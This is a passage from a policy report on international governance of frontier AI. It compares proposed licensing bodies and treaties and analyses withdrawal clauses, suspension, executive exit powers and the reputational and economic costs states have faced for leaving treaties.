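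Britain was absent because its prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The article also adds India to the absent governments and suggests that some of these governments might want to lead an initiative of their own.

France did so within weeks. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories pledged to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Six countries and ten companies signed, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that they had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. Five of the six countries had already backed the September statement. The US Treasury Secretary took part in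 the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Some critics think a new institution is the wrong priority. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law. He is probably right that an agreement would take years. Enforcing existing law would also reach most leading developers, since they are American, but would do little about Chinese developers that stay out of both markets.

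### What the UN has done since

Guterres welcomed the September statement on the day of its launch and urged governments to explore the institution. Two days later, the Security Council met to discuss AI at France's initiative. CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), reported that the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation. This position was easy to take while the United States was certain to refuse, so it is weak evidence of the limits China would accept.

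In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. The draft supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI, and did not cover military uses. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour and that there were 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) put the abstentions at 47, citing the UN, and reported objections from the United States and the European Union.

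The draft won 58% of the votes cast for or against, but well under half of the UN's members supported it. In March 2024 an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had attracted more than 120 co-sponsors. Some of the opposition in November may have been to Russia as the sponsor, and a Russian diplomat said Western governments disliked the passages on sharing technology. The draft gave the UN no new power over any developer. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but even if approved, it would only be a recommendation.

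At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres went further and asked governments to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* in The Brussels Times. Only governments can give such a framework powers.

### A pause ordered by national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give the safety institutes a much larger role. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as the technology improved. The earlier proposals the paper reviews put the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Developers above it would have to let the institutes, or other public bodies, test their models at intervals during training. Accredited private auditors could check the companies' security and management. The rules would ideally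 cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its development would have to pause. The paper is less clear about who would order the pause. Its abstract describes an international network of institutes with "authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations leave it to states to ensure that the pause happens. If the institutes judged an American company's model unacceptable, the company would stop only when the American government forced it to. The treaty would legally oblige that government to act, so it could be highly binding but would be hard to enforce.

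The recommendations also lack a voting rule. If the institute in the developer's own country decides alone, its government effectively controls the decision, and the network adds little independence. A majority vote of all the institutes would be more independent but would let foreign officials stop an American project. Security clearance requirements favour the home institute, because they may prevent the others from seeing the evidence.

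The paper is also unclear about what should happen when tests are inconclusive. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next sentence requires a pause if they determine that it does. Under the first standard, the company should stop because it has not shown that the risk is acceptable. Under the second, it can continue because the institutes have not determined that the risk is unacceptable.

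Inconclusive results are likely to be common. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes a test for it isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers by themselves, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. An institute that halted a valuable project on weaker evidence would struggle to get others to recognize its authority.

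### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks until that can be done safely.

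Their draft divides training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

Further training of models that predate the treaty would face a stricter limit of 10^23 operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The hypothetical training run in the first section, at 3.5 × 10^26 operations, would be 350 times the ban's threshold of 10^24.

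Two bodies would run the agreement. A technical body, led by a Director-General, would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules. An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could dismiss them. Its members would pay the regular budget. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the technical body.

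These vetoes can prevent a training run from starting, but they can also keep one going after it has started. Suppose a Chinese company applies to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations. The American inspector can refuse, and the run doesn't begin. If both inspectors approve and the model later shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but China could veto the order and the run would apparently continue. The draft therefore protects each country strongly against the other's new projects, but less so against projects it has already approved.

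Changing the limits is also difficult. In an emergency the Director-General could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. A fixed limit becomes more permissive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could, after three years, produce a model that would originally have needed 27 times as many. The draft tries to slow this by also restricting AI research. If those restrictions failed, a country that wanted looser rules could get them by refusing to update the threshold.

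The Council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a party suspects cheating. If the consensus rule applied to those approvals, either country could block a visit to its own data centres. The proposal doesn't rely on these visits alone, since both governments are expected to keep gathering intelligence independently.

Other countries would have far less say. A French company that wanted to train a model using 10^23 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no vote on the Council. The Council could invite France to a discussion, or the two founders could agree to admit it as a member. The paper defends this arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies. It compares the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's. The resemblance is slight, because the IAEA's board is much larger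 and usually decides by majority.

A larger council that decided by majority would have more authority, but it would be much less attractive to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting that the body will have no independence from these two countries, its most important members. It would be independent of all other members and its decisions would bind them, rather like the Security Council.

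Scher and colleagues expect members to enforce the agreement through diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if necessary by disrupting a dangerous project directly. This could be effective against a smaller country, but enforcement against either the United States or China would depend mainly on the other. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

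### Licensing power and the two leading states

No existing body that includes both the United States and China has licensing power. The UN includes both countries, but its AI bodies can only advise and discuss. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but neither country is an EU member. Senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety when they met on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, but such talks don't create a body with powers of its own.

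The table below compares the bodies and proposals. The scores are this report's own judgements, based on the rules described above. The scores for the proposals are especially uncertain.

| Body or proposal | United States and China | Independence (own score) | Bindingness (own score) | Enforceability (own score) | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Both belong to the UN | High | None | None | No |
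| Global Dialogue | Both may attend | Low | None | None | No |
| Network of institutes | United States only | Low | None | None | No |
| Council of Europe convention | United States signed; China did not negotiate | Low | Low to medium | Low | No; each party decides on bans |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China leads it | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No known power |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Neither | High | High | High | Yes, mainly after release and only in the EU market |
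| Institution in the September statement | Neither signed | Undecided | Low as described | Undecided | Not as described |
| Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Both needed | Undecided | High | Low | Yes, through the states |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Both, each with a veto | None from these two; high from others | High | Low against these two; medium against others | Yes, before training; later pauses open to veto |

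## Withdrawal clauses and the law of leaving

The Council that Scher and colleagues propose could forbid an American training run this year and have no legal authority over the United States next year, if the country had withdrawn by then. Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a party's lawful, unilateral departure from a treaty or organisation. How quickly a state can withdraw depends mainly on the treaty's withdrawal clause. General rules apply where the clause is missing or incomplete.

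### The general rules

The rules for leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Negotiators can therefore write almost any exit rule. A state that joins also accepts the exit conditions, as the law professor Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). If it announces its departure without meeting them, it is still a party, and it breaks the treaty if it stops complying.

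Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The article was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an earlier version for the UN's International Law Commission, had proposed listing the treaties that states could and could not leave. Technical cooperation agreements and the founding treaties of international organisations were among those they could leave, and disarmament treaties were among those they could not. The Commission could not agree on the lists. An AI treaty could easily have revived the argument, because a treaty that created a licensing body would found an international organisation, but its limits on training runs would resemble disarmament.

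States have sometimes left organisations whose treaties had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies walked out of the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. According to Helfer, such states soon came back, accepted that they had only stopped participating for a time, and paid part of the dues they had missed. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but the UN committee that monitors the covenant concluded that no party could withdraw from it, and the Secretary-General took the view that every other party would have to consent. North Korea apparently gave in, since it submitted an overdue report to the committee in 2000.

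Leaving the exit clause out of an AI treaty would give the other members a good legal argument against a departing state, but not much more. The argument would be weaker against the United States, which has never ratified the Vienna Convention. It accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, but lawyers disagree about whether Article 56 is one of them.

Article 62 allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to abandon a treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited new environmental knowledge, among other changes, but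 the judges did not accept that such developments were completely unforeseen. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because models had improved faster than expected would face the same objection, since rapid progress would be the main reason for having the treaty.

Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but Article 70 preserves obligations that arose earlier. Suppose a member of a licensing body allows an unlicensed training run in March, gives notice in June and leaves in December. It still owes reparation for the March run after leaving. Another unlicensed run in October would also be a breach, because all obligations continue during the notice period. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over earlier violations.

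Negotiators can extend these duties. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after a party leaves.

Two other default rules would matter to an AI body. Under Article 44, a state must normally leave the whole treaty or none of it, so a government that objected only to licensing would also have to give up its access to test results. Under Article 55, a treaty normally continues for the remaining parties however few they are. If the United States left, China would still have to obey the limits until it completed its own withdrawal. A notice period can shorten this delay. If the treaty required twelve months' notice and China gave notice a week after the United States, China would be bound for only a week longer.

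### What withdrawal clauses require

Some treaties let a state leave whenever it likes. Others require it to stay for some years, give its reasons, decide that its supreme interests are in danger, or wait for a war to end. The table gives the terms of one treaty for each kind of clause.

| Main requirement | Treaty | Terms of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund | A member may leave at any time; exit takes effect when the Fund receives written notice |
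| Minimum stay | Paris Agreement on climate change, Article 28 | No notice in the first three years; exit takes effect one year after notice |
| Stated reasons | Anti-personnel mine convention, Article 20 | Notice must fully explain the reasons; exit takes effect after six months, or after any armed conflict the state is then engaged in |
| Supreme-interests finding | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article X | The state must decide that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and describe them in a notice three months ahead |
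| No exit during armed conflict | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Article 17 | A supreme-interests finding and twelve months' notice; a state at war when the notice runs out stays bound until it is no longer at war |

The Council of Europe's AI convention belongs in the first row, with its notice period of about three months.

A minimum stay can hold a state for much longer than the notice period alone. The earliest exit date is easy to calculate:

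earliest exit = the later of (date of decision, end of minimum stay) + notice period

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which had come into force the previous November. The agreement did not allow the United States to give notice until 4 November 2019, and withdrawal took a further year. The exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, 41 months after the announcement and the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. Huikuri (2023) points out that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days before Trump's successor rejoined, and concludes that the exit clause largely muted the withdrawal's effect.

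The timing was partly luck. The minimum stay protects a treaty only during a state's first years as a member, and the three-year minimum had passed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States gave notice that month and left a year later.

In 2017, the United States also had a faster way out of the Paris Agreement. Under Article 28(3), a state that leaves the underlying UN climate convention leaves the agreement too. The United States had belonged to the convention since the 1990s, well beyond the required minimum, so it could have left both with one year's notice. Governments that add strict AI limits to a looser framework convention would need to check that members cannot escape those limits by leaving the convention.

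Some treaties repeat the minimum stay. Under many conventions of the International Labour Organization, a state may withdraw only during one year in every ten. If it misses that year, it stays bound for another ten. A ten-year cycle would be too long for most governments in a field that changes as fast as AI, but a window every two or three years might be acceptable.

Supreme-interests clauses are much less strict than they sound. Under the NPT's clause, the withdrawing state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their agreement. North Korea used this clause when it announced its withdrawal. By contrast, a state that invokes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention has to show that circumstances have changed, and other parties can dispute its claim.

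The same wording already appears in a proposed AI treaty. *Article XV* of the draft, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, copies the supreme-interests test but lengthens the notice period to twelve months. During that year, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A state that left because it wanted to build such AI would have a strong reason to refuse.

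The armed-conflict rule gives a withdrawing state the least control over its exit, but it applies only if the state is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends. Under the prohibition treaty, a state at peace when its twelve months expire can leave, even if war breaks out the next day, so a government that expects a war can leave early. In an AI treaty, this rule would do nothing about a peacetime race between rivals. It might also deter countries that are often involved in long conflicts abroad, including the United States, because they could be unable to leave for years.

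### How long the notice usually is

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. According to Helfer's summary of the results, 60% had an exit clause. The notice period was most often twelve or six months, and some treaties also barred withdrawal until they had been in force for a certain number of years. Almost all the human-rights agreements had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

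The 60% figure is probably too low for the kind of treaty that would create an AI body. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, and exit clauses seem to be more common in treaties with many parties. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90% of them.

A missing withdrawal clause may also matter less in a treaty that expires by itself, because a state that can wait for the end date has less need of a right to leave. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration.

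*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) summarises the same book's findings on waiting times. Notice periods tend to be longer where parties are tempted to cheat, and minimum stays tend to be longer where governments doubt that they will keep their own commitments. An AI treaty would have both problems, so this evidence suggests it would have a long minimum stay followed by a long notice period.

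The major arms control treaties don't follow this pattern. The NPT requires three months' notice, and so did New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required six months. These periods are short for agreements in which cheating could be very dangerous. Nuclear powers were probably unwilling to commit themselves for longer on a matter of national survival. The United States and China might well take the same view of frontier AI.

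States do use their exit rights. *Exiting Treaties*, a 2005 article by Helfer, counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 agreements, or 3.5% of the total, which averaged about eight withdrawals each. Most treaties never lose a member, but once one state has left, others often do too. The figures can't show whether later members left because of earlier departures or because they shared a complaint.

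### Reasons that nobody has to accept

Most treaties let a state leave without explaining why. A few, mainly in arms control, require reasons, but two cases suggest that this requirement does little to stop a state that is determined to leave.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union, on the theory that better defences would drive each side to build more missiles. It had a supreme-interests clause, which required a withdrawing party to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice, explaining that hostile states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to attack the United States, and that several countries were developing long-range missiles. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia had no legal means of rejecting the explanation.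 The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

The limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained the United States more than the duty to give reasons for leaving it. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed some missile-tracking tests because they might have violated the treaty. Construction of new interceptor silos in Alaska began on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. The notice period probably delayed the silos by some months, whereas the duty to give reasons delayed nothing.

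The convention banning anti-personnel mines requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons, but not to find that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention, and on 1 April Finland announced that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined the convention. Their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

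The convention requires a "full explanation" of a state's reasons but gives the other parties no procedure for judging that explanation. Helfer (2019) remarks in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that such requirements are easily satisfied. The five governments had a serious case, however, so their departures are weak evidence of how a state with a poor excuse would act. Having to publish a bad reason might embarrass some governments into staying, but it seems unlikely to keep a country from leaving if it believed it was losing an AI race.

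Ukraine had more reason to want mines than any of the five, but it was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead.

### Suspension without withdrawal

A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it but remains a party. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. A state may also suspend in response to another party's material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty, or after a fundamental change of circumstances. The mine convention does not provide for suspension, so Ukraine's declaration needed one of the other grounds.

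Russia had tried something similar with New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and blamed American hostility over Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but did not mention suspension. Russia promised to respect the limit on warheads, but it stopped sending the United States data about its forces and continued to refuse inspections. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and within months withheld its own data. No court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

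For Russia, suspension had clear advantages over withdrawal. It took effect immediately, was easy to reverse, and left American forces under the same numerical limit. But neither side could use inspections to check that the other was keeping its promise. A member of an AI body could likewise promise to respect the compute threshold while shutting out inspectors. If the body decided by consensus, the member might even keep its veto, unless the treaty took away the votes of states that suspend.

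A state can also stop complying with a treaty before its notice period ends by suspending its obligations. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It suspended its own obligations the same day, saying that a new Russian missile violated the treaty. If that was correct, the breach gave it legal grounds to do so. The United States remained a party for six more months but did not consider itself bound by the ban.

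In a treaty with many members, one state's breach does not normally free all the others. Article 60 makes an exception where a breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament is the standard example. An AI treaty would probably qualify. If China secretly trained a prohibited model, the United States could suspend the limits for itself without waiting for a vote. Article 65 would require it to notify the other parties and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency, which the United States would probably claim. A government that wanted to escape the limits would also be tempted to accuse a rival of cheating and invoke Article 60.

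A state can do considerable damage to an international body without taking any formal step. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, counts withholding funds and not participating among the informal ways states loosen their commitments. If the largest member of an evaluation body stopped paying and sent it no models, the body would have little to evaluate, even though its membership would be unchanged.

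### Who can take a state out

Under international law, whether a withdrawal is valid depends mainly on who signs the notice. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can withdraw a country from a treaty, and other states do not have to ask whether the official had permission at home. That permission is a matter of domestic law, which is vague in most countries. According to Helfer's survey, only 43 of 190 written constitutions deal with leaving treaties, and all but four of these require the legislature to approve at least some withdrawals. Most other countries have no written rule, and the executive usually acts alone.

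The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but does not mention leaving one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to two, and President George W. Bush later withdrew from it without a vote. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the treaty ended.

When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress challenged him in court. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1979 without deciding who had the power to withdraw, which in practice left that power with the president.

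A president who can withdraw alone can act faster than a government that needs the legislature's approval, because a legislature takes time to debate. If that government cannot find a majority, it has to stay in. A new government can also reverse the country's position more easily when one person decides. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice since 2016, all by presidential decision. Presidents can use this power on a large scale. The United Nations University (2026) notes that the United States recently announced plans to leave 66 international organisations.

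Courts and parliaments have slowed withdrawals elsewhere. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the prime minister needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union. Parliament gave it, and the government sent its notice on 29 March. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, but its High Court ruled the following February that the government should have consulted parliament first. The government revoked the notice in March, which Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to do at any time before the notice takes effect.

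A longer notice period gives domestic courts more time to stop an unconstitutional withdrawal. The South African ruling came in time because the notice period was a year. With three months' notice, the country would have left before the judgment. The exit would then have been valid under international law despite being unconstitutional, unless the violation was so manifest that another state should have noticed it. That exception might not apply to withdrawal at all.

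Legislative approval can be quick when the legislature agrees with the government. All five countries leaving the mine convention put the decision to their parliaments. The Baltic states still gave notice about three months after their ministers recommended leaving, and the six-month notice period made up most of the time between the recommendation and their exit.

Congress has tried to limit the president's power. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it in court, but an earlier law did not stop a withdrawal. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers argued that the requirement was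 unconstitutional. The United States left that November.

China's constitution gives the decision to end important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, its legislature, which on paper is a stricter rule than the American one. But Helfer expects the executive in authoritarian states to decide on withdrawal whatever the constitution says, and the Communist Party controls the committee. Either country's leader could therefore end an AI treaty between China and the United States alone, subject only to any agreed notice period.

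## What leaving has cost states

A government that can legally leave an AI treaty within months still has to consider what it would lose. It would give up the ordinary benefits of membership, and it may also face exit costs, which are any other losses that leaving causes.

If the United States left a body that licenses frontier AI, other governments might trust its promises less. The country would lose influence over rules that American companies might still have to follow abroad. The remaining members could retaliate by refusing to cooperate on other issues, or shut American models out of their markets. The United States would also have to replace whatever the body had supplied, for example by spending more on intelligence about Chinese training runs.

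### How often states leave and return

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, using news reports, archives and other records. It covers only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Of the exits, 387 were voluntary withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year across more than 500 organisations, and the rate has not risen recently.

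The count leaves out agreements without an organisation of this kind. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a guide by the same two researchers, gives New START and the Paris Agreement as examples. The count therefore omits the arms control withdrawals described earlier, even though they are the closest precedents for leaving an agreement that limits AI training.

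About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later rejoin it, though an earlier estimate by the same researchers was 40%. The United States announced in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, effective at the end of 2026. Some states come back because the organisation has changed or because they have a new government. Others find that leaving was more harmful than they expected. The possibility of returning probably makes leaving easier, because a government can treat the decision as reversible.

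According to Good Authority, two-thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate change, though an exit alone rarely produces deep reform. Announcing a departure can be enough to win concessions. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge each other. It obtained lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended.

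### Damage to reputation

States that leave seem to lose some trust. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that withdraw are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. That last cost doesn't apply to the United States and China, which have permanent seats.

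The most detailed evidence on how other governments react comes from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*. He used the United Nations' treaty register, which covers 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. One departure can prompt others, so he studied only the first state to leave each treaty while the rest stayed in, which left 222 cases. For each case, he counted how often other states ratified treaties that the departing state already belonged to, before and after it announced its exit.

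A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because states might have been ratifying fewer treaties anyway. Schmidt therefore compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states outside it:

effect of exit = change in members' ratifications − change in non-members' ratifications

His example has two members and four non-members. The members' average falls by 1 ratification, from 1.5 to 0.5, while the non-members' average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The effect of the exit is the difference between the two drops, half a ratification per member. In the real data, he matched each member with non-members that had similar trade, power and past cooperation with the departing state.

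Members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than non-members in the seven years starting with the announcement. The effect was largest four years after the exit, at 9.8%. Non-members hardly changed their behaviour. When Schmidt repeated the calculation as if each exit had happened two years earlier, he found no drop, so the decline does not seem to have started before the announcement. He concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the partners it leaves rather than its reputation worldwide.

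In absolute terms, the effect is small. The average treaty in the study has about 25 members, which together would normally make 368 such ratifications in seven years. After a member leaves, they make about 29 fewer, or roughly one fewer each. If the United States left an AI treaty and each of its former partners then stayed out of one other treaty, that would be a small loss compared with a lead in frontier AI.

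The effect was stronger than average when a major power left or when a state left an international organisation's founding treaty. Schmidt reports damage in security, economic, human-rights and environmental cooperation, but it spread more readily to other subjects when the departure had larger material consequences for the remaining members. An American departure from an AI licensing body would have all of these features. However, only nine of the 222 cases involved security treaties, too few for a separate estimate.

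Schmidt's evidence on security comes from a case study. In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces, and American troops had to leave the country. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether that included "the dead Americans in military cemeteries". President Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but some American and West German officials still pressed for harsher terms in the talks that followed. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but cooperation was back at its earlier level by 1972.

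### Why the average cost is low

The 2025 study also looked for material losses, such as lost trade or investment, among states that left economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total. It found that these losses were limited on average. This seems to support the idea that states can leave without losing much, though the average covers only states that chose to leave.

Studying only the members that left an organisation can understate what leaving would cost members in general. Suppose ten members would each gain 5 units by leaving, and their exit costs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The four members with costs below 5 leave, and a researcher who studies only those four finds an average cost of 2.5. The average for all ten is 5.5, because the other six stayed when leaving would have cost them at least as much as they would have gained.

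von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name this selection as one reason to expect low material costs. The other two are that states can find substitutes for what they lose and that they may gain something by leaving. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed annual dues of about $550,000. It rejoined after its finances improved. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger found a substitute when they left the Economic Community of West African States, since they formed an alliance of their own.

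The United States or China could therefore face a high cost for leaving an AI body even if the average cost is low. Even a high cost might not keep them in. In the example, if the gain from leaving rises from 5 units to 9, eight members leave, including some with costs of 7 and 8. A government might expect a gain that large if it thought one more unrestricted training run would give it a decisive lead.

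### Majority votes and independent officials

Members may also be more likely to leave a body that has more power over them. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) tested this on 188 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014. It scored pooling (here, binding decisions by majority vote) separately from delegation. Delegation scores run from 0 to 6, with three points for an independent secretariat and one each for enforcement, monitoring and dispute settlement.

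With other factors held constant, pooling more than doubled the probability that a member would leave. A body with the highest delegation score was almost four times as likely to lose a member as one with the lowest. Both effects were stronger for democracies and statistically indistinguishable from zero for autocracies. The proposed explanation is that voters can punish a democratic government for accepting decisions they dislike. The effect was strongest for a democracy whose preferences differed sharply from those of the other members, a description that would fit the United States in many organisations.

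Even so, withdrawals were rare. The 188 cases came from more than 160,000 observations, each covering one membership for one year, so a typical member had roughly a one in 860 chance of leaving in a given year. Doubling that chance makes little difference to most organisations, but it could matter more to an AI body that depends on two members.

The result for delegation is fragile. It appears only after the Cold War, and it disappears when Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild use the more detailed scores of Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, or when they stop counting the independent secretariat three times as much as the other features. *The tyranny of the majority?*, another paper by the two researchers, finds instead that members are less likely to leave when they delegate more, perhaps because independent officials look for decisions that most members can accept. Pooling still makes exit more likely.

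Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested in several ways for a link between a body's authority and withdrawal, and found no systematic one. There may still be an effect that is hard to detect, because governments are unlikely to give a body much power unless they expect to agree with it. The evidence linking majority voting to withdrawal is more consistent than the evidence linking independent staff to it. If that pattern holds for AI, the United States would be more likely to leave a body where other governments could outvote it on licences than one that sent neutral inspectors to its data centres.

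### Brexit

The United Kingdom's departure from the European Union is the most expensive recent exit. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, has long assumed that leaving will reduce productivity by 4% in the long run compared with staying. The economist Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the loss was already larger, with GDP lower by 6% to 8% and business investment by 12% to 18%.

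These estimates depend on a guess about how Britain would have grown if it had stayed. That guess is harder to make because the pandemic and the rise in energy prices came soon after Britain left and affected countries differently. The lower estimate is that national output is 4% smaller, which in an economy of about £3 trillion is a loss of some £120 billion a year. The campaign to leave claimed that Britain sent the EU £50 million a day, or about £18 billion a year. The lower estimate of the loss is more than six times that figure, which overstated what Britain would save because it ignored the country's rebate.

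Most of the estimated cost of Brexit comes from lost market access. British exporters now face customs checks and paperwork, and must prove where their goods were made. Market access is also the main benefit of EU membership, so the estimates can't separate the cost of leaving from the loss of that benefit.

Before Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the Treasury warned that leaving with a trade agreement like Canada's would make the country's GDP about 6% lower after fifteen years than if it stayed. Many voters doubted the forecast or cared more about immigration and self-government, and 52% voted to leave. A government could likewise leave an AI treaty despite large economic losses if it came to see the treaty's limits as a loss of national control.

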